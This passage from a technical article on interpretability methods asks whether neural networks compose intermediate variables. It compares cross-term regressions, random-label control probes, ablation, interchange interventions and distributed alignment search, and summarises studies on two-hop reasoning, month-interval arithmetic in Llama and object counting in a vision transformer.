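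The likely reason is that the XORs have less variance than the features they come from. In Marks's data, "not" appeared along the first principal component and "Alice" along the third, while their XOR became visible only from the sixth. If the XOR is a third as large as a in the activation, a lightly penalised probe gives it a third of the weight. The prediction is then proportional to a − ab/9. When b changes, this falls from 10a/9 to 8a/9, so the sign is still correct.

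Newgas's network supports the same conclusion. The squared weights on the four groups sum to 46 for a single input, 64 for AND and 267 for XOR. A ridge penalty therefore biases a decoding probe toward the single input over the combinations, even though both are available.

There is less agreement on why the XORs exist. Marks tested whether they arise by chance from random weights by repeating the experiments on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, and took the results as evidence against this. Marks thought it most likely that a probe can add up faint signals from many useful features, each slightly correlated with "both a and b". A reader suggested interference, in which the network's representation of a changes slightly when b is present, perhaps because both compete for the same attention heads. Another suggestion was that early layers compute many combinations because any of them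 might turn out to be useful in later layers.

Newgas's result makes an accidental origin more plausible, though it comes from a network with one layer of neurons. The evidence on language models is also limited. The original training and test statements were not fully independent, although that flaw would tend to lower the scores. One reader tried a similar experiment with product reviews on another model and got over 90% for the separate features but at most 75% for their XOR.

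The cause of these interactions matters less for the cross-term test than how common they are. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of networks that compose show an R² gain, and so do 80% of networks that don't. Observing a gain would then raise the odds of composition by a factor of only 95/80, or about 1.2.

### Random labels as a control

A version of this problem arises with probes that label words as nouns or verbs. Such a probe might be accurate because the activations contain grammatical information, or only because it has memorised each word's usual label. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure memorisation in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a second probe to predict it. Since these labels have nothing to do with grammar, the second probe can succeed only by memorising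 them. They defined selectivity as the first probe's accuracy minus the second's.

These are their results for ELMo, an early language model, with 45 grammatical labels:

| Probe | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

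The large neural network's high score is weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe did almost as well on labels with no meaning. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2 against 96.6) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words.

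*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task looks nothing like natural language. A word's control label never changes, so the best strategy is pure memorisation, whereas many real words change their grammatical role with context. The method is still used, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), which applies it to MasakhaPOS, an existing dataset of part-of-speech labels.

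The idea also applies to cross-terms if the researcher gives random labels to combinations of features rather than to words. In the earlier example, the networks receive two digits, a and b, from 0 to 9. The lookup table has one unit for every pair, so a linear probe can decode the last digit of a + b perfectly, but it can decode a random number assigned to each pair just as well. The shared sub-circuit has ten units for the last digit of the sum. A probe on these units also decodes the last digit perfectly, but its expected R² for the random numbers is only 9/99, or about 0.09. These figures are for a probe fitted to all 100 pairs, since no probe could predict a random label for an unseen pair.

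High selectivity would show that the activation favours the proposed combination over arbitrary ones. Low selectivity is harder to interpret because a network could compute the proposed quantity and keep the separate pairs decodable in the same layer.

### The same scores from different mechanisms

Even an activation that contains exactly the right combination does not show how the network arrived at it. Suppose two networks report whether the sum of two digits is even. One first computes the last digit of the sum and then checks whether it is even. The other looks up the answer for each pair. With all 100 pairs equally common and a negligible ridge penalty, encoding regressions give these R² values:

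| Feature family | Output of either network | Layer before, two-step | Layer before, lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| An indicator for each value of a and of b | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| An indicator for each last digit of a + b | 1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| An indicator for every pair | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output columns must match because R² depends only on the features and the activation for each input, and the two networks give the same output for every input. Adding families, adding data or choosing a better penalty cannot distinguish the networks at the output.

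The scores at the layer before separate these two networks, but a third network could have the same scores there as the network that adds. It could store the last digit of the sum for each of the 100 pairs in an earlier lookup table and copy the result into ten units. The scores would match because a regression describes which function of the inputs a layer contains, and many mechanisms can produce the same function.

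Researchers can narrow the possibilities by examining every earlier layer and by testing the network on pairs absent from its training data. Unlike an adder, a lookup table fails on new pairs. Evaluating the regression on held-out data cannot replace this test, because the network may have been trained on all the inputs held out from the probe.

### Composition without a gain

A network may still be compositional even if adding cross-terms does not improve the fit. The intermediate variable may be a plain sum, account for too little variance to raise R² noticeably, or depend on a product that the researcher left out. The combination may also appear at a layer or a position in the text that nobody examined.

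Two-step factual questions, such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", are a hard case. If the facts are arbitrary, no formula can derive Bob's mother from features of "Bob" and "mother". The only products certain to identify her are indicators, one for each pair of person and relation. With 1,000 people and 17 relations, there are 17,000 indicators, and they fit any function of the pair equally well.

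Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, studied such questions by measuring how much a network has to store. They invented between 1,000 and 250,000 people and gave each one 17 randomly chosen relations to others and four properties, such as an employer. They trained transformers with 250,000 to 15 million weights to answer questions about these people. Earlier research had found that transformers can memorise about 2 bits of information per weight, so the amount a network of a given size learns should show how efficiently it stores the facts.

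Identifying one of 1,000 people takes about 10 bits. Counting only the relations, three ways of answering would need the following storage:

| Method | Items to store | Bits | Weights needed at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise every two-step answer | 289,000 | 2.9 million | 1.4 million |
| Store each fact twice, once for each step | 34,000 | 340,000 | 170,000 |
| Store each fact once and use it for both steps | 17,000 | 170,000 | 85,000 |

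A transformer runs its layers in a fixed order, so after finding Bob's mother it cannot go back to an earlier layer to look up her boss. Johnston and colleagues therefore expected it to need two copies of each fact, one in earlier layers and one in later ones. Of the three methods, this two-copy method best fitted the measured capacities when the model had to answer directly. When the model could write out the intermediate person first, the measured capacities approached those for a single copy.

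The answers that directly answering transformers gave to new questions also fit the two-copy explanation. A network that memorises whole questions should fail on every question left out of training. A network that stores two copies of each fact, one for each step, should answer a new question correctly if training included its first fact as a first step and its second fact as a second step. The transformers did so, but they could not use a fact as a second step if it had appeared in training only in one-step questions or as a first step.

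Johnston and colleagues also trained linear probes to decode the intermediate person, at several positions in the question and in all four layers. The probes did not reveal the difference. In the largest network, which answered almost perfectly, the best probe had a loss of 3.67, compared with 6.47 for uninformed guessing. Control probes for an arbitrary relation of the first person, whether or not the question asked about it, reached 3.76. The activations contained information about the first person's relations in general, and hardly more about the one in the question.

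In a smaller network of 890,000 weights, the intermediate person was easier to decode after training that led to memorising (a probe loss of 4.64) than after training that led to composition (5.46). A researcher who relied on the probes could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which training led to composition. The comparison is imperfect because the network that composed had a much higher loss on the questions.

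The memorising networks came from a variant with only four relations. Its training set had ten two-step questions for each one-step question, so memorising the two-step answers reduced the total loss faster at first. The small networks used up their capacity on these answers and never learned the individual facts. They would have done better overall by composing, but only after losing some of the answers they had memorised. A lookup table is therefore a realistic rival explanation, even when composition would be more efficient.

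The capacity method also has weaknesses. On one-step questions, Johnston and colleagues measured about 1.6 bits per weight instead of 2, and the two-step curves bent in ways the simple theory does not predict. They also knew exactly how much information their invented facts contained, which nobody knows for ordinary text. The agreement between capacity and generalisation is more convincing than either measurement alone. Johnston and colleagues tried only linear probes without cross-terms, so their study does not test the R² gain directly. It does show that a network can behave in every measured way as if it composes while these probes find almost no sign of the intermediate step in its activations.

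## Testing whether the network uses the interaction

An activation can contain an interaction that later layers do not use. To find out whether the network uses it, a researcher has to change the activation during a run and check whether the answer changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. Accurate decoding does not show that the network uses the interaction, because a least-squares probe can decode almost perfectly along a direction that has no effect on the output.

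### Removing, keeping and swapping

Suppose a network outputs ab + c, and a researcher thinks it first computes the product z = ab. When a, b and c are 2, 3 and 1, the output is 7.

Ablation removes the part of the activation that seems to hold z:

1. Estimate that part, for example as the interaction between a and b, or as the activation's component along a probe's direction.
2. Run the network on an input and subtract the part at the chosen layer.
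3. Let the remaining layers finish, and see whether accuracy falls.

A fall suggests that the network needs something in the removed part, but not necessarily z. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained a small transformer to compute a² + b mod 113. The task does not involve b², yet a linear probe decoded b² with 100% accuracy because the activation identifies b. Erasing all linearly decodable information about b² lowered the network's accuracy, which wrongly suggested that the network uses b². The erasure had damaged the representation of b itself. Interchange tests, described below, correctly showed no role for b².

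Ablation can also show whether two tasks share a sub-circuit, which regressions cannot do. Lepori and colleagues trained another transformer on two tasks that both need the remainder of a after division by 29. One task also needs the remainder of b after division by 31, and the other the remainder of c after division by 23. The researchers searched for the weights that compute each remainder, then removed them:

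| Weights removed | Accuracy on the task with b | Accuracy on the task with c |
|---|---|---|
| For the remainder of a | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| For the remainder of b | 3.2% | 28.1% |
| For the remainder of c | 48% | 4.8% |

Both tasks depend on the same weights for a. The weights for b and c each affect mainly one task, although the weights the two tasks use still overlap considerably.

Replacement is the reverse of ablation. The researcher keeps only the part of the activation in question and replaces the rest with the activation's mean over all inputs. If the network still answers correctly, but does much worse with the mean alone, that part is enough by itself. The comparison with the mean is necessary because later layers can look up the inputs again at earlier positions in the text.

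Interchange swaps a part between two inputs:

1. Run the network on a source input, say 4, 5 and 9, and save the part of the activation that seems to hold ab.
2. Run it on the base input, 2, 3 and 1, and overwrite the same part with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish.

If the part holds ab and later layers use it, the answer should be 4 × 5 + 1 = 21. If later layers ignore the part, the answer stays at 7. If the part holds the finished answer, the network outputs 29. An answer of 21 is much better evidence of composition than a drop in accuracy, because general damage would rarely produce 21.

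### Learning which part to swap

The part that holds z rarely consists of whole neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that computes the AND of two inputs coded 0 and 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if the units sum to more than 1.8.

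For the inputs (0, 1) the units are −0.34 and 0.94, and for (1, 1) they are 0.60 and 1.28. Copying the first unit's value from (1, 1) into (0, 1) makes the units add up to 1.54, so the answer stays "false". If the first unit held the first input, the answer would change to "true". It does change if the rotation is undone before copying and restored afterwards, because the units then add up to 1.88.

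Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds a suitable rotation by training:

1. Write down the proposed algorithm, including z, and choose a layer and a number of dimensions for z.
2. Draw many pairs of base and source inputs, and use the algorithm to calculate the answer with z taken from the source.
3. Rotate both activations, swap the chosen coordinates, rotate back and let the network finish.
4. Adjust the rotation, but not the network's weights, so that the network's answers move closer to the calculated ones. Repeat from step 2.
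5. Report the share of swaps that give the calculated answer, known as interchange accuracy.

As *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains, a perfect score on every variable means that every possible swap has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge two pairs of objects and answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They then swapped the coordinates for whether each pair matches between inputs. Interchange accuracy reached 100% with DAS, but only 60% in a search over groups of whole neurons. The coordinates might have held the objects themselves instead of the result of comparing them, so the researchers searched those coordinates for the first object's identity. That search scored about 51%, no better than guessing, so the network had apparently computed the comparison.

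The result was different for a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word, such as "car" in place of "taxi". Swapping the coordinates for "the first word implies the second" worked in 100% of cases. But a further search split those coordinates into two parts, one for each word, with 97 to 98% accuracy. Copying both words also copies the relation between them, so a perfect interchange score does not show that the network has already computed the relation. A cross-term regression is useful here because separate copies of the two words would produce no R² gain.

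DAS can also find effects in an untrained network. It raised interchange accuracy above chance when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 input numbers, though not when the untrained network was small. A score therefore needs to be compared with the score from a network with random weights. The scores above may also be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers computed them on the same data they used to find the rotation.

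### An interval the prompt never states

*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* combines a complete analysis of cross-terms with interventions. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts about a conference that runs between, say, January 13 and March 13. The prompt adds that this is as long as the time between May 13 and a date that the model has to supply. If the three months are A, B and C, the answer is

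D = C + (B − A)

counted around the year, which here is July. The prompt never states the interval B − A, so the model has to infer it.

The researchers tested the model on all 1,728 combinations of months in ten wordings. The right month was the model's first choice 62% of the time and among its top three 85% of the time. They used the top-three figure as their main measure. Random guessing among the twelve months would score 25% on it.

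They then applied the ANOVA formulas to the activation at the last token, which gave pair interactions AB, BC and CA and a triple interaction ABC. Information about the interval B − A can appear only in AB, because knowing one of the two months leaves every interval equally likely. For the same reason, the answer D can appear only in ABC.

The mode fraction measures how well an interaction is organized. For AB, it is the share of the interaction's variance that depends only on B − A, which equals the R² from regressing the interaction on twelve indicators, one for each value of B − A. For BC, CA and ABC, C − B, A − C and D take the place of B − A. A pair interaction between two sets of twelve months can vary in 11 × 11 = 121 independent ways, and 11 of them depend only on the difference, so the chance level is 11/121, or 0.09. For ABC it is 11/1,331, or 0.008.

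An interaction's energy fraction is its share of the activation's total variance. With all combinations included, it equals the R² gain from adding indicators for that interaction to the regression. If the activations were unrelated random vectors, each pair interaction would have an expected energy fraction of 121/1,727, or 7%, and ABC would have 77%. A large energy fraction for ABC therefore means little unless its mode fraction is also high.

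In the middle layers, all three pair interactions were strongly organized by their differences. The energy fraction of AB peaked at layer 15 of the model's 32 layers, which the researchers number from 0. Around layers 17 and 18 it began to fall, while ABC suddenly became organized by the answer and its energy fraction rose sharply. (The researchers left out prompts in which two months coincide, since these had unusually large interactions that would have distorted both measures.)

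To find out which interactions mattered, they removed each one from the last token's activation, or kept only that interaction and the mean:

| Interaction | Effect of removing it | Effect of keeping only it and the mean |
|---|---|---|
| AB | Accuracy drops most around layers 15–17 | Accuracy holds until about layer 17 |
| ABC | Accuracy drops sharply after layer 17 | After layer 17, accuracy exceeds the unmodified model's |
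| BC | Hardly any | Accuracy drops sharply around layers 14–15 |
| CA | Hardly any | Accuracy drops sharply around layers 14–15 |

### Well organized but unused

The BC and CA interactions had the same kind of clear structure as AB, yet removing them hardly affected the model's answers. A researcher who ran only the regressions could easily have concluded that the model uses all three.

The regressions could not have identified the order of the steps. Since D = C + (B − A) is the same as D = B + (C − A), the model could first compute the interval from A to B and add it to C, or first compute the interval from A to C and add it to B. The structure in CA is what the second route would need, but the ablations suggest that the model takes the first.

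The comparison is not perfectly even, because the AB interaction was also larger, so removing it changes the activation more than removing BC or CA. At layer 15, in the one wording the researchers give figures for, AB had an average length of about 3.3 for months that differ, compared with 1.2 for BC and 1.7 for CA. But the replacement and steering experiments also point to AB, so size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

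Control prompts suggest that the unused structure can arise merely because months occur together in a prompt. In one control, the model had to name the month after C, so A and B were irrelevant. In another, it had to repeat the second of three dates. The pair interactions had small energy fractions in these controls but could still be strongly organized by their differences. The ABC interaction stayed close to zero on both measures, as it did when the researchers replaced the months with fruits.

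### From the interval to the answer

The researchers next tested whether the ABC interaction depends on AB. They removed AB at layer 15, ran the remaining layers and repeated the decomposition in each one. ABC no longer became organized by the answer at layer 18. Some organization returned in later layers, but ABC's energy fraction stayed well below normal. This is good evidence of composition, because the later result does not form normally without the earlier one.

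The researchers also steered the answer to test whether the model uses the interval as an interval, which an ablation cannot show. They averaged the AB interaction over all pairs of months with the same interval, then took the difference between the averages for two intervals and added it to the activation. If the model gets the interval from the AB interaction, lengthening the interval by four months should move the answer by four months. Steering with these differences worked best between layers 15 and 17. From layer 18, steering with averages for the answer D worked instead.

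The interval also carried over between subjects. The researchers took AB interactions from similar prompts about hours of the clock and inserted them into the prompts about months, which restored accuracy the model had lost when they removed its own AB interaction. In the Llama models, transfer worked better from hours to months than from months to hours. ABC interactions transferred much less reliably, though rotating one subject's directions to match the other's helped. Perhaps the model can represent an interval in the same form for both subjects, but has to represent an answer in a form from which it can name a month or an hour.

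AB mattered at an earlier depth than ABC in all seven models tested, which had 3 to 24 billion parameters and came from four families. The tasks also included weekdays and musical notes. In the Gemma models, the change from AB to ABC took place over several layers.

All of these tasks use arithmetic on a cycle, with a definite answer. The method needs every combination of inputs, so adding a fourth month would raise the number of prompts per wording from 1,728 to 20,736. The interventions also do not show which neurons compute the interval or add it to C. However, Feucht and colleagues found neurons that do addition in the same model, and these are in layer 18, where ABC becomes dominant.

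### Ridge probes and interchange on the same networks

When researchers invent the function a network must learn, they know every intermediate value and can compare probes and interventions directly. Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026) did this in *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction*, using tree-structured functions. Eight inputs feed four two-input functions, whose outputs feed two more, and those feed a final one. In each function, half the variance comes from a sum of single-input terms and half from a product. They trained the networks only on the inputs and slightly noisy final outputs.

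The researchers fitted a ridge probe for each intermediate value in each hidden layer. For the interchange tests they used Boundless DAS, a version from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) that also learns how many dimensions each value needs. They swapped one intermediate value at a time and compared the network's answer with the true function's output after the same swap, again using R² as the score.

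They tested ordinary networks, networks whose connections copy the tree, and a new design with learned wiring, in which each neuron has a learned position and connects only to nearby neurons. These are some of the scores, averaged over 16 functions and over the values at each level of the tree:

| Network | Values | Hidden layer | Probe R² | Interchange R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | First level | 1 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
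| Learned wiring | First level | 1 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Copy of the tree | First level | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Learned wiring | Second level | 3 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Learned wiring | Second level | 4 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

If a layer held only functions of single inputs, a probe could reach an R² of at most 0.5 for the first-level values, because the other half of their variance is interaction. All of these networks scored above 0.5, so they had combined the inputs. But the ordinary network and the one with learned wiring had almost the same probe score in the first layer, while their interchange scores differed by 0.20.

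The last two rows show a larger gap within a single network. In the fourth layer, a probe still decodes the second-level values well, but swapping them there no longer has the predicted effect. The network has probably already combined them into the next value and no longer uses the originals. The probes and the interchange tests did agree that simpler values generally appear in earlier layers and more complex ones in later layers.

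An interchange score can be low even when the network uses the value being tested. A network that has learned the function imperfectly will give wrong answers after a swap even if it uses the right value, and the ordinary networks were generally less accurate than those with learned wiring. Zhou and colleagues also point out that they searched only for separate blocks of coordinates, so they could miss a value that the network stores in an overlapping or nonlinear form.

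### Weakly decodable but influential

The opposite mismatch can also occur. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied a 12-layer vision transformer trained to count between one and ten black shapes in an image. The model divides the image into patches and computes an activation for each patch and for an extra "CLS" token, which it uses to produce its answer. It counted correctly in every test image.

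Huang and Chang took two images that both contained a square, one of which also contained a rectangle. They copied the activation for the square from the two-object image into the same place in the one-object image. The square was the same in both, so one might expect no change. But when they did this in the middle layers, the model's answer rose from 1 to 2. They also trained linear probes to decode the total count from each kind of activation:

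| Activation | Layers | Decoding the count | Effect of copying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object patch | Middle | Weak | Changes the answer |
| Object patch | Final | Over 90% accurate | None |
| CLS token | Middle | Over 90% accurate | None |
| CLS token | Final | Over 90% accurate | Changes the answer |

Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still moving information from the object patches to the CLS token in the middle layers, but has finished by the final layers, so the count remains in the patches without affecting anything. This would also explain why copying the CLS token in the middle layers has no effect, since later layers keep updating it. The model may therefore use the information even if one swap has no effect.

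The weak decoding may be partly due to the probes, because each activation has 768 numbers and the dataset had only about 750 training images. In further tests with three or four objects, however, copied patches moved the answer towards the right count without reliably reaching it. This suggests that the middle-layer patches hold only a rough version of the count.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found similar gaps between decoding and causal effect in two models that handle both images and text. In Chameleon-7B, probes could distinguish spatial problems from logical ones at every layer, but the causal effect was concentrated in an early layer. In BAGEL, decoding worked best in particular layers, but intervening along a single direction had no effect.

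### Cross-terms fitted to the output

Cross-terms can also be used in a regression that predicts the model's behavior. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* uses one to predict a model's response when only some of the 16 strongest features in an activation are kept. Each feature has an even chance of being kept. For each prompt, the researchers tried 384 subsets, fitted the regression to 256 of them and tested it on the other 128.

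The smaller regression has an indicator for each retained feature, and the larger one adds a term for each of the 120 pairs. An interaction that later layers ignore cannot raise R² in this regression.

The researchers tested six behaviours in each of three language models. The single effects alone ranked the subsets almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978, and adding pairs raised this to 0.996. Replacing the pairs with an equal number of random triples usually gave a worse ranking, so the improvement did not come only from having more terms.

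Pairwise effects mattered much more when the researchers added 16 published steering directions to Llama-3.1-8B and measured its overall response to 1,400 exam questions. The directions' individual effects explained about 36% of the variance in this response across held-out combinations, and including pairwise effects raised this to 61%.

These gains show that the features interact in their effect on the output, but not that the model computes a named quantity from them, since nonlinear layers tend to produce interactions anyway. The researchers prove that the interactions are zero if everything after the chosen layer is linear over the states tested.

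### Activations that no input produces

All these methods can create activations that would never occur in normal use. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), this happens often. The change is harmless if it lies in directions that later layers ignore. But it can also activate a hidden pathway, so that the network gives the predicted answer by a mechanism it never normally uses.

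For example, suppose an activation has two numbers. The first equals z, which is +1 or −1, but later layers don't use it. The second is always 0, but if it weren't, later layers would add twice its value to the network's answer. That answer is normally z, which the network gets from another position in the text.

A researcher now swaps the component along the diagonal between the two numbers. If the base has z = −1 and the source has z = +1, the swap changes the activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The answer becomes −1 + 2 = +1, as if the network read z from this activation. The swap also works in the other direction. DAS could easily select this diagonal, because it searches for directions whose swap produces the predicted answers.

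*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that Makelov and colleagues had constructed a case in which an intervention succeeds for the wrong reason, and that Wu and colleagues had argued about how often such cases arise in practice. The question is hard to settle in a real network because nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason. Measuring how far an activation has moved is not enough, since harmless changes can be just as large.

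One remedy is to train DAS to keep swapped activations closer to natural ones, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proposes. In the example, this would count against the diagonal because it gives the second number a value it never has on real inputs.

Researchers can also test the interaction with milder interventions. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, pairs still improved the ranking when each feature had a 75% chance of staying instead of 50%. When the researchers removed only half of each feature's contribution, the unexplained share fell, and in eight of nine settings the single effects ranked the subsets better. Some of the original interaction therefore came from the severity of the intervention.

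The experiments with months are partly open to the same objection, since no prompt produces an activation with only a mean and one interaction. But removing BC or CA also creates an unnatural activation, and this hardly changed the model's accuracy. The researchers also calculated the interactions from ordinary runs, without searching for directions that would change the answer, so their results are much less likely to depend on a hidden pathway than those of a DAS search.
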